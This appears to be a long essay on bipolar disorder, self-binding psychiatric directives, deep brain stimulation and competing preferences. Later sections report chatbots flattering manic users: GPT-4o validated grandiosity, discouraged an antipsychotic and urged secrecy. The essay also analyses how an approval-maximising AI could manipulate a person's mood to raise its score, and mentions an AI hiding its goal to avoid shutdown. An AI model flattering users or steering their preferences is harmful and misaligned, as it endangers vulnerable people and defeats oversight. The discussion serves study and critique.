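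Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) gave some version of the same reason, that illness distorts their thinking and so the wishes they have when well should be followed. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing risk (13%), or other benefits, such as a greater sense of control (8%). One already had such an arrangement with mental health staff and said it gave them back the power. Many answers referred to depression as much as to mania, and some supporters wanted protection from a wish to die that disappears when they recover.

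All but one of the 37 ambivalent people worried about practical problems, such as a plan being out of date or not fitting the crisis that came. Half of the 65 opponents had similar worries. But 40% of opponents said their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and the same share thought overruling it might be disrespectful or breach their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote, and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

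One opponent defended mania itself, saying that they enjoyed it, felt happy and productive in it, and behaved most destructively when severely depressed. They expected a psychiatrist to press them to accept treatment for both mania and depression. In theory, a directive could solve this, because the person could request treatment for depression but not for mania. But Gergel and Owen's scheme requires a clinician to approve the document, and this respondent did not believe that any psychiatrist would be convinced.

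People who have been detained or treated against their will do not seem to turn against self-binding. Among supporters, 36% had ever been detained, compared with 25% of opponents, although the second figure represents only 16 people. *Why have I not been told about this?*, the first report on the survey, found more interest in self-binding among people who had had compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. The survey used a charity's mailing list, so it probably reached few people who like their elevated states and avoid psychiatrists. Gergel writes in Bipolar UK's *Do people with bipolar want to request enforced treatment in advance* (2025) that she has benefited from a self-binding directive herself, but she concludes that nobody should impose one on people who do not want it.

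### Dutch law and English reform

The Netherlands is one of the few countries where self-binding directives have legal force. The law has provided for them since 2008, and a new act on compulsory care replaced the original rules in 2020. The person must have capacity when they draw up the directive with their psychiatrist. When the circumstances it describes arise, the psychiatrist must still get a judge's authorisation. The judge examines whether those circumstances have occurred, not whether there is a risk of serious harm, which is the ordinary test for compulsory care.

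Very few people in the Netherlands use self-binding directives. *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), an official monitor of compulsory care, reports that authorisations based on these directives rose from about two a month to three. Dutch courts issued 15,655 care authorisations of all kinds in 2023, so about one in 430 was based on a directive.

Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had a directive, thirteen professionals who had worked with them and a policy expert. Their accounts suggest why so few people have one. Many professionals have never heard of the directives, and writing one takes a long time. The courts can also be too slow. In 2023 judges took nearly 13 days on average to rule on a request for any kind of authorisation, whereas an episode can develop in two or three. One nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court,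 agreed that a patient needed treatment immediately, but the authorisation still did not arrive within the expected three days. The Dutch government has since proposed a shortened procedure for these cases.

Deciding whether the trigger has occurred is hard too. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but she found it difficult to tell when excitement was becoming hypomanic. Another patient's sister warned the clinical team that things were going wrong. The team had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but a few weeks later it was clear that the sister had been right. In a third case, the directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward did not find out about the directive for a week.

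The people van Melle and colleagues interviewed valued the directives anyway. They said the directives gave patients more control, made compulsion less humiliating, and sometimes made it unnecessary by reminding people what they had wanted. Hardly anyone raised philosophers' objections. This is only weak evidence against those objections, since someone who thought it wrong to bind a later self would not have signed a directive.

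English reform stops well short of the Dutch law. The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces advance choice documents, in which people who have capacity record how they would want to be treated if they lose it. Health bodies will have to tell people at risk of detention about these documents, and clinicians will have to consider them, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). The College adds that the Act does not create a statutory right to have one, which a parliamentary committee had recommended. NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts, says a clinician who departs from a document will have to give a reason. Under the Act's section *Help and information for patients*, health bodies in England must consider the particular benefits of making a document within a year of leaving hospital, when memories of the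 episode are fresh.

P could use an advance choice document to describe his warning signs and ask for early admission. It would give his doctors a strong reason to assess him sooner, but it would not lower the threshold for detaining him. The government expects to take about ten years to put the whole Act into effect, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary, *Mental Health Bill receives Royal Assent*.

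### Why should the earlier self rule the later one?

Suppose a man, Leo, writes a directive in January. In May he becomes manic and refuses treatment, but the hospital follows the directive and treats him. By August he is well and thinks the hospital should have left him alone, and he still thinks so five years later.

In January Leo wanted the treatment, and in May he didn't. Both wishes were his, but a later wish usually overrides an earlier one. A new will replaces an old one, and someone who joined a monastery at 20 may leave at 30. In May, Leo also knew exactly what the elevated state was like, while in January he could only remember it. And he had to undergo the treatment in May. It isn't obvious why he should have had the authority to order it four months earlier, when he was calm.

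Gergel and Owen answer mainly by appealing to capacity. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of precedent autonomy, which holds that what people want while they are autonomous takes priority over what they want when they are not. On this view, Leo's January decision takes priority because he could weigh it then and could not in May, not because it came first.

If Leo lacked capacity in May, his later disagreement does not show that the doctors wronged him, just as a surgeon who operates with valid consent does not wrong a patient who later regrets the operation. Leo's disagreement does entitle him to revoke the directive in August. But if he had capacity in May, this reply does not support the hospital.

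The appeal to capacity explains why Leo's refusal in May carries less weight, but not why an old document should settle the matter instead. In Dworkin's own example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood transfusions in advance and later, in a deranged state, begs for one. Dworkin holds that doctors must follow the earlier refusal. Many people who are happy to see P treated will hesitate to let that patient die, which suggests that they care about the patient's welfare as well as capacity. In Leo's case somebody has to decide, and his own considered instruction deserves great weight because it is a better guide than a stranger's guess, though it could still be wrong.

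The philosopher John Davis appeals instead to how long a person holds each set of wishes. On this view, the wishes P has when he is not manic represent him better than those he has for a few months, because he holds them for most of his life. If each of P's twenty or so admissions belonged to a separate three-month episode, he has been manic for about five of the 28 years since he was 20. Davis thinks this can justify overruling even a competent refusal. Gergel and Owen use duration more cautiously, as evidence that a sudden change of values may reflect lost capacity.

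This reply has different implications for Leo at different times. In May his calm standpoint had lasted longer, so the reply supported treatment. But if he believes for the next thirty years that the hospital should have left him alone, that will be his longest-held view on the subject, and nobody could have known this in May. Like the attempt to count only Mr. M.'s settled desires, the reply depends on how the person happens to have divided their time, and it would require the monk to stay in his monastery. How long someone has held a view is some evidence of how much it matters to them, but it doesn't give the view authority.

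A more practical defence is that people are often grateful afterwards. Daniel would have been, and Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients thought in retrospect that their involuntary treatment had been justified. But Leo is not grateful and never will be, so if gratitude were what justified treatment, treating him was wrong. Relying on later approval is also awkward because the treatment may help to produce it, since a person who has just recovered on medication is judging in the mood that the medication promotes.

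Gratitude is more useful as evidence about the next episode than as justification for the last one. When Leo recovers, his psychiatrist should ask whether he would want the same treatment again. If he says no, the directive should be revoked. If P has been through the treatment twice, hated it both times and still renews the document, that is much better evidence of what he wants than a first draft. Each treated episode therefore tests the directive, provided that someone asks and the patient feels free to give an unwelcome answer.

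Of the three replies, only the one based on capacity could have justified treating Leo against his will in May, and only if his doctors assessed him honestly. The same reply would also support a decision, made earlier while the person had capacity, to leave mania untreated, which supporters of self-binding may not want.

### A capable man chooses a manic life

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who was admitted to hospital, three years after he received a deep brain stimulator, with mania caused by the stimulation. He was grandiose and chaotic, had run up serious debts, and could not make competent decisions. A mood stabilizer did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe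 that he could not leave his bed, and no setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday activities. While he was not being stimulated, his doctors judged him competent to decide, and he chose stimulation and the ward. He went there under a legal committal, as he wished.

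Patients rarely face so stark a choice between a stable mood and good control of their movement. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reviewed 82 patients with brain stimulators at a San Francisco clinic, nine of whom (11%) had developed an elevated mood. Lower or slower stimulation, or a different electrode contact, often resolved it. But in several cases the contacts that raised the patient's mood were also the ones that best controlled their movement. One man's movement was poorly controlled at a lower setting, so he went back to a higher one on his own and became talkative and driven again.

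If we accept P's directive because he had capacity when he wrote it, it seems we must accept this man's choice too. He could weigh the options when he decided, and he knew he would lose that ability. If he had later demanded to leave the ward or asked the doctors to switch off the stimulator, precedent autonomy would have required them to keep to the arrangement. A decision made in a calm mood would then have bound him to remain manic.

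He chose to be able to move and accepted mania as a consequence. Leentjens and colleagues do not report that he enjoyed it. The case therefore doesn't show that a clear-minded person would choose euphoria for its own sake, and it is no evidence that mania is a good way to live. But his reason doesn't affect his authority to make a binding choice, because if only choices that doctors found sensible were binding, the outcome would depend on the doctors' values.

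A more important difference is that P's directive brings him back to a state in which he can revoke it. The man with the stimulator chose to leave that state, perhaps for good. This is a serious reason for caution about any such choice, but his doctors could turn the stimulation down every few months, wait until he could decide again, and ask whether he still wanted the arrangement. He would have to spend some time bedridden, but he could still reconsider.

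Suppose Amira, calm and well informed, writes a directive to protect her good weeks. If she becomes hypomanic, she wants her doctors and her husband to leave her alone unless she goes two nights without sleep or spends more than £1,000 in a day. Anyone who would enforce P's request because P had capacity when making it has to take hers just as seriously. The Dutch patient whose directive allowed a bit of excitement had already included a similar provision.

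The law treats the two requests differently. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch psychiatric directives centre on requests for treatment, and that doctors can override an advance refusal if the person poses a risk of serious harm. Mental health law in England can also override an advance refusal. There is a reasonable case for this when a manic person endangers somebody else, but the justification is the danger, which would apply whatever the person had written. It does not justify ignoring Amira's directive during a harmless week, and her limits on sleep and spending address much of the worry that the week will become harmful.

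### When somebody is capable in both states

The man with Parkinson's disease could decide competently in only one state, so his doctors knew which answer to follow. Choosing is harder when a person has capacity in both states and gives opposite answers, as Mr. M. seems to have done on and off his medication. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) discusses this problem for people with brain stimulators.

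They distinguish two ways a device can affect a decision. A threshold effect changes whether the person has capacity, while a supra-threshold effect leaves capacity intact but changes what the person chooses. In their invented example, a woman with Parkinson's disease develops bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer. When it is off, she feels more confident and prefers a harder operation to remove the tumour. She understands and weighs the options in both states.

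Meier and D'Sa recommend offering such patients a cross-check, in which they make the decision once with the device on and once with it off. If the answers agree, nothing more needs to happen. If they differ, there are five ways to proceed:

| Strategy | Reason for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the device's usual state | The patient lives in that state most of the time | The usual state may change later |
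| Follow the latest choice | The patient has had most time to reflect and learn | It may come from a state they have hardly lived in |
| Follow the earliest choice | Often the same as the choice made in the usual state | It allows the least reflection and would require a change in the law |
| Show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state | It gives the most detailed picture of what they want | It is slow, and they still have to judge from one state or the other |
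| Redesign the options until both answers agree | It removes the conflict | It may be impossible, or leave too little real choice |

Meier and D'Sa do not choose between the preferences a person has with the stimulator on and those with it off, because that would require a theory of the authentic self. They also warn against assuming that the preferences with it off are the real ones, since a stimulator can become part of who somebody is. A patient with capacity may refuse the cross-check, and doctors must still respect the decision.

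The exchange of reasons shows most clearly why these conflicts are hard. A doctor writes down the patient's reasons word for word, changes the device's setting, waits for the earlier effect to wear off, asks again, and then shows the patient the earlier reasons. If the answers still differ, the patient has no neutral state in which to choose between them, because the device is always either on or off. The same problem arises without a device, because people are always in some mood. Leo, for example, is manic when he reads in May what he wrote in January.

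Moods are also much harder to switch than stimulators. Meier and D'Sa think cross-checks could work with short-acting drugs, but many standard psychiatric drugs take too long to leave the body. Mr. M. could not find out what he thinks off lithium by stopping it for an afternoon, and stopping it for longer would risk a rebound. He would have to rely on the mood changes that happen anyway, writing down his reasons in each mood to read in the other.

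Following what he wants in his usual state, or his latest choice, raises the same problems that desire theories of well-being had with his case. Redesigning the options is more promising. On medication he may care most about keeping what he has built, and off it about not feeling dulled. In both states he might accept a lower dose, a limit on his bank account and an agreed point at which full treatment starts. If he can't find a plan he would accept in both states, his doctors have to follow the latest decision he makes with capacity, even if it contradicts an earlier one.

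## How do today's AI chatbots respond to elevated mood and to stopping medication?

Someone deciding whether to take lithium can now ask a chatbot as well as a doctor, including in the middle of the night, when a manic person may have nobody else to talk to. Some past versions of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, encouraged people in elevated states, and in one well-documented case its replies discouraged a manic man from taking an antipsychotic. OpenAI's own tests suggest that later versions respond better, but most of the published evidence is about models that ChatGPT no longer offers.

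### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. The company acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

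VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had been praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Widely shared screenshots appeared to show it congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. A screenshot may leave out earlier messages or instructions that prompted the reply, so we can't tell from these examples how common such replies were, but OpenAI's own account of the update makes the screenshots believable.

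The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Immediate ratings are a particular problem with medication, because somebody who has just stopped lithium will probably rate congratulations above a warning, and the rating will not change if they relapse two months later.

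### Why agreement suits an elevated mood

*Position* (2026) argues that when training rewards affirmation, a model learns to confuse emotional support with endorsement. "You sound excited about this" offers support, whereas "This will make you rich" endorses the user's belief, and a user who is already sure of success may prefer that endorsement.

Suppose Daniel had described his restaurant to such a chatbot in March and it had praised the plan. If he had taken the praise as evidence and proposed a second restaurant, the chatbot would have praised the larger plan too. Elevated mood can already reinforce itself when people read their own energy as a sign of brilliance, and the chatbot's praise would support the same interpretation. A friend might also encourage him for an evening, but would eventually go to bed or ask about his sister's savings. *Technological folie à deux* describes a feedback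 loop of this kind between human biases and chatbots' tendency to agree. The title refers to a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion on to another.

Most of this research concerns delusions. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2025), in *Chatbots and delusions*, argues that chatbots could also worsen mania without reinforcing any false belief. He suggests they could do this by reinforcing elated mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with racing thoughts, fuelling hypersexuality, and keeping people from sleeping.

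As a test, Østergaard opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. The replies matched his enthusiasm and followed his changes of topic. ChatGPT drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress he said he had met during a family dinner, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would respond to the positions of the planets. When he dropped the pretence and asked whether it could see the problem, it accurately listed the risks, though it had not taken them into account in its earlier replies.

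Østergaard acknowledges that this was a single conversation in which he may have led the chatbot on. He also did not compare its replies with those given to a cheerful user without bipolar disorder. If they were the same, the test would show that ChatGPT was enthusiastic with everyone, which is harmless for most people. He did not test the effect on sleep, only pointed out that the conversation could have gone on all night.

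### A manic man asks what mania is

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, came to a London emergency department after about a week of euphoria, racing thoughts and grandiose beliefs. He had slept a total of roughly five hours over six nights. The episode followed an event at which he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He later gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o that had continued until he was in the emergency department.

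When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, ChatGPT told him he had "a billion-pound brain". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. By that reasoning, anyone who asks whether they are manic can conclude they aren't. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake his awakening for mania or psychosis.

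The chatbot sensibly told him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also recommended supplements and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He declined the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

The doctors judged that he lacked capacity to consent to admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act. He then agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Some weeks later, during a voluntary stay at a private hospital, he was hypomanic and again refused the drug. This time the clinicians found that he had capacity and stopped the olanzapine, and he recovered over the following weeks. His refusals did not lead to lasting harm, but the chatbot's advice was dangerous at the time because he was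 psychotic and had hardly slept for a week.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were more likely than the chatbot to have caused the episode. They found no request for flattering answers in the transcript, although the patient could have made one in another chat. He reports that a different language model, given the same prompt, suggested he speak to a doctor. If so, not every chatbot would have encouraged him. He was also acutely ill and refusing a new drug, whereas Amira had been well for months when she asked what would happen if she stopped lithium.

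### Did the chatbot cause the episode?

People in mania talk more, sleep less and start projects, so they would probably use chatbots heavily even if chatbots had no effect on mood. To establish that a chatbot contributed to mania, researchers need to show at least that heavy use came before the first symptoms.

The order of events is fairly clear in one Danish case. A man in his twenties, with no history of mental illness or drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. About a month later, his family noticed a marked change in him. Over the next eight weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies confirmed these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He was eventually admitted to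 hospital with a severe manic episode.

He and his psychiatrists believe ChatGPT helped cause his mania. However, he was also finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and many people have a first manic episode in their twenties without using a chatbot. He kept using ChatGPT in hospital, where his symptoms seemed to improve. He later said he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to get out, so the apparent improvement may not be good evidence against ChatGPT's role.

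A British case is harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with total insomnia, pressured speech and delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and cold symptoms, so a physical illness could explain much of her condition.

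Larger studies so far provide little evidence about mania. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a search of Danish psychiatric records for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026), and the researchers identified 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, and fewer than five cases mainly involved mania, hypomania or a mixed state. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

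Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the study can't show how common either experience is. It also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. There are fewer cases of mania, so conclusions about it must be at least as cautious. It is plausible that agreeable chatbots prolong or intensify some episodes, but there is much less evidence that they start them.

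### How many users, and do newer models do better?

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put the number of users at 560,000 a week.

To produce the estimate, the company wrote detailed guides to the signs of such emergencies and used automated analysis to look for those signs in conversations. It warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some people who are well. The estimate is seven users in 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged four healthy people in 10,000, more than half of those it counted would be false alarms. The system could also miss people, since somebody who is manic may only ask for help with a business plan. The figure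 combines psychosis with mania and is meant to capture emergencies, so it provides almost no information about hypomania.

OpenAI also compared an updated version of GPT-5, released that month, with earlier models:

| How OpenAI judged replies to users with signs of serious mental illness | Earlier model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT use | GPT-5, August version | 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
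| Clinicians' ratings (n = 677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer unsatisfactory replies |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | 92% satisfactory, up from 27% |

All three results point to a real improvement, but it looks smallest where clinicians did the judging, perhaps partly because they were comparing the update with a different model. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. OpenAI reports that experts reached the same conclusion about a reply 71% to 77% of the time across its mental health tests. The tests measure how well replies match OpenAI's own description of a good answer, not what happened to the users. They also don't count the opposite mistake, in which the model treats a happy person as ill.

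OpenAI had removed both GPT-4o and that version of GPT-5 from ChatGPT by mid-February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes, which run to August 2026, list several newer models but contain no later estimate of how many users show signs of mania. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would include mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models.

Such tests are difficult to design. Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model a question, challenging its answer and checking whether it changes the answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) notes that this method can miss sycophancy when users share personal experiences, because those disclosures already shape the first reply. Pass-or-fail grading can also hide sycophancy. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that 1,658 responses,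 almost 19% of the total, passed but still scored high for sycophancy. The paper warns that a user with grandiose ideas would be especially at risk, although it did not test manic users.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* adds that risk tends to build over days or weeks, so testers should assess whole conversations, not just single replies. Simulated patients could help with this, and *PSYCHE* (2025) describes one built on a language model to test chatbots that carry out psychiatric assessments. Its manic version was euphoric, self-important and consistent in denying that it was ill. But it showed possible flight of ideas, the rapid jumping between topics typical of mania, only when testers asked it to keep talking about its thoughts. A chatbot could do well with this patient and still follow a real one from topic to topic, as ChatGPT did with Østergaard.

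### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible" and to avoid paternalism. Users can change many of the default rules but not the most basic ones, such as those against contributing to direct physical harm. OpenAI admits in the document that its models do not yet fully follow it.

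In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of the guidelines for its models to cover signs of delusions and mania. When users express distress or ungrounded beliefs, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

This guidance fits the man in London, who thought he might have created a parallel universe. It fits Amira less well, because in her good week she was neither distressed nor deluded. If she later says that she wants to stop lithium and knows she may relapse, the model has no false belief to correct. Her plan could still harm her, so the rule against reinforcing harmful ideas conflicts with the rule about autonomy. A reply could respect both rules by telling her how soon relapses tend to come, warning her not to stop suddenly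 and suggesting that she plan it with her psychiatrist, without congratulating or scolding her.

In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic asks its chatbot Claude to consider people's long-term well-being as well as what they want now, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it, Claude should generally lean towards autonomy. This seems to favour giving Amira an honest answer over trying to manage her. The guidance is less helpful with Daniel, because his plan endangers his sister's money and he may not be able to weigh the risk. Anthropic also says Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

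### Detecting mania from a phone or a watch

A chatbot has only the user's messages to go on. Other systems look for signs of mania in phone and wearable data, such as how long a person sleeps, how much they move and how often they use their phone. They learn the person's usual pattern and raise an alarm when it changes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Managing Bipolar Disorder* suggests that a chatbot could then respond to early signs of mania with relaxation or mindfulness exercises.

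These systems can fail in both directions. Amira slept four hours a night for six days, so a watch would probably have raised an alarm about a week she still values. The Danish man's smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night during a severe manic episode, so an alarm based on sleep alone would have missed it.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when a detector sounds accurate. Suppose a person has one elevated episode a year, and a detector catches 90% of episodes but gives a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. In an average year the person would get two or three false alarms and about one correct one. Many of the false alarms would probably come when the person had fallen in love, gone to a festival or stayed up late to finish something they cared about.

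A real system that predicts diagnoses rather than episodes has a similar problem. PsyPost reports that Østergaard's group trained an algorithm on the health records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Of every 100 patients it labelled high-risk, about 13 later received one of the two diagnoses. That may be good enough to decide whom a psychiatrist should assess more carefully, but it would be a poor basis for treatment.

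The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. If Amira's phone shows a question about her sleep, she can ignore it. If the phone alerts her psychiatrist, who already wants to raise her dose, she may have to convince the psychiatrist that she is just having a good week.

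## Could a happiness-promoting AI justify suppressing a pleasure that people value?

When a phone sends an alert, a person still decides about treatment. Suppose instead that an AI system controls Amira's tablet dispenser, can change the dose, and talks to her every day. Its developers have given it the goal of making her happy. Whether it would try to end her good week depends on what the developers meant by "happy".

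### What the goal implies

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to define happiness as something the system can maximise. An IEET article on the book describes how an AI told to "make us happy" might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains and keep us in a permanent "bliss loop". The AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else. That knowledge wouldn't change its goal, but it could help the system avoid being shut down.

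An AI that maximised pleasure from moment to moment would therefore induce hypomania rather than treat it. If its only tools were Amira's tablets and its own conversation, it would stop the lithium and encourage the late nights. It might step in if her thoughts became frightening, as Ruth's did, but only to bring back the pleasant part.

An AI that maximised pleasure over a lifetime would behave more like a cautious psychiatrist. In the invented one-year ledger, it would treat the patient with 120 depressed days and leave alone the one who never gets depressed. But it would not object to the elevated days themselves. It would install a device that could make all 365 days elevated, because that year would score 2,555 points, compared with 250 for the treated patient.

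Some people think preventing suffering matters more than adding pleasure. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), the interviewer describes David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, as a lexical negative utilitarian. On the strictest version of that view, no amount of pleasure can make up for preventable suffering. An AI that followed this version would give up all 40 of a patient's elevated days to prevent a single depressed one. It would have no reason to give lithium to somebody who never suffered, and the tremor it can cause would be a reason not to.

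An AI that followed present wishes would treat Amira whenever she wanted treatment and stop whenever she didn't, which could put her through the same cycle as Mr. M. Of the four goals, this one is closest to how companies have trained chatbots on users' ratings, and researchers have studied its difficulties.

### A person whose approval depends on mood

Planning problems in AI often take the form of a Markov decision process. The AI's actions move the world from one state to another, a fixed reward function scores each step, and the AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. They write θ for a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they allow the AI's actions to change θ as well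 as the world. An AI that adds up the approval people express along the way is then maximising

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the AI's action, and θₜ is the state of the person doing the scoring.

A similar small model shows what happens when θ includes mood. Its numbers are invented and measure how much each self approves of a day, not how pleasant the day is.

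| | Day with treatment | Day without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Euthymic self | +6 | −4 |
| Elevated self | −2 | +8 |

Assume that treatment prevents every elevated day. Over 360 days, the totals are:

- with treatment: 360 × 6 = 2,160
- without treatment, 60 elevated days: (300 × −4) + (60 × 8) = −720
- without treatment, 330 elevated days: (30 × −4) + (330 × 8) = 2,520

An AI that summed approval would treat the person who has 60 elevated days, which seems sensible. But if it could extend the elevation past 300 days, it would score higher by withholding treatment. When euthymic, the person would still object to every untreated day, but the AI would have left very few euthymic days on which to do so.

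The AI's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it takes 30 days to bring on lasting elevation, and the person disapproves throughout those 30 days. The two plans are level at 1,080 points on day 180, and after that the elevated one gains two points a day. An AI that planned three months ahead would treat this person, but one that planned a year ahead would not. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person's average approval is higher in the long run, an AI with a long enough horizon will bring about the change, even if the person hates the idea beforehand. Moods are reversible, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover bipolar disorder, but the arithmetic is the same for as long as the AI can keep the elevation going. A short horizon isn't a reliable solution, because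 an AI that considered only today would ignore a depression due next month.

Some evidence suggests that approval can reward the wrong behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could disempower them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on simulated users' feedback produced harmful behaviour targeted at some of those users. Neither study was about mood, and real people may react differently from the simulated users in the second.

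Part of the problem is that an elevated person may approve of nearly everything. *“Valence Disorders” in Mental Health & Personality* suggests that we should expect mania if almost all of a person's thoughts have positive valence, meaning roughly that they seem good. On that account, some of the +8 reflects the mania itself, and the same person might have given treatment a +7. An AI could correct for this by asking each self how much it prefers one option to the other, which would remove the bonus for putting people in a generous mood. This wouldn't help in the model, where the two selves have opposite preferences of ten points each.

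### Whose approval should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose scores an AI should maximise. Six of them work out as follows in the model.

| Whose scores count | What the AI does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each day's self, summed over the year | Prolongs elevation beyond 300 days if it can, and otherwise treats | Rewards the AI for creating the self that approves |
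| Today's self, for today only | Treats on euthymic days and stops on elevated ones | Ignores everything that happens later |
| The self at the start | Treats all year if the start was euthymic, and never treats if it was elevated | Ignores any later change of mind |
| The self at the end | Withholds treatment and makes sure the last day is elevated, for 2,880 points | One elevated day secures approval of the whole year |
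| The selves the person would have had without the AI | Treats if 60 days would have been elevated, but not if 330 would have been | Nobody can observe the year without the AI |
| Every self the person could become | Acts only if no self would be worse off than under inaction | The AI may never be able to act |

Under a rule that favours the present self, the AI would respect what Amira says today and have no reason to plan a lasting change in her. But it would also stop her treatment just as an episode began to break through.

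Favouring the earlier self is close to following a self-binding directive, except that nobody checks her capacity and she can never revoke it. It also makes her treatment depend on her state when she switched the system on. If she was hypomanic that day, the AI would refuse her treatment for the rest of the year, however often she asked for it in euthymia. Carroll and colleagues describe a further problem, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though he knows it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet. He hates it, but the AI keeps him a poet because the earlier Derek would have approved.

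The seemingly fairest rule, which requires every self to agree, forbids treatment in the model because the elevated self would score a treated year at −720 and an untreated one at 2,880. This assumes that inaction means no treatment. If Amira has taken lithium for a year and the AI takes over a full dispenser, inaction could mean letting it keep dispensing tablets. Stopping them would then need every self's agreement, and the euthymic self would refuse. The rule therefore gives opposite results for the same woman with the same wishes, depending on what was already happening when the AI arrived. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define. They also suggest that if no action is acceptable to every self, developers should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

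The rule that counts the selves she would have had without the AI does better here than the other rules might lead us to expect, because the AI can't gain by changing her mood. If her illness would naturally have produced 60 elevated days, treatment scores 1,680 and no treatment scores −720. If it would have produced 330, treatment scores −480 and no treatment scores 2,520. But the rule favors the preferences held in whichever mood the illness would have produced most often. If a man would have been depressed for 300 days and, while depressed, thinks treatment is pointless, the AI would leave him untreated.

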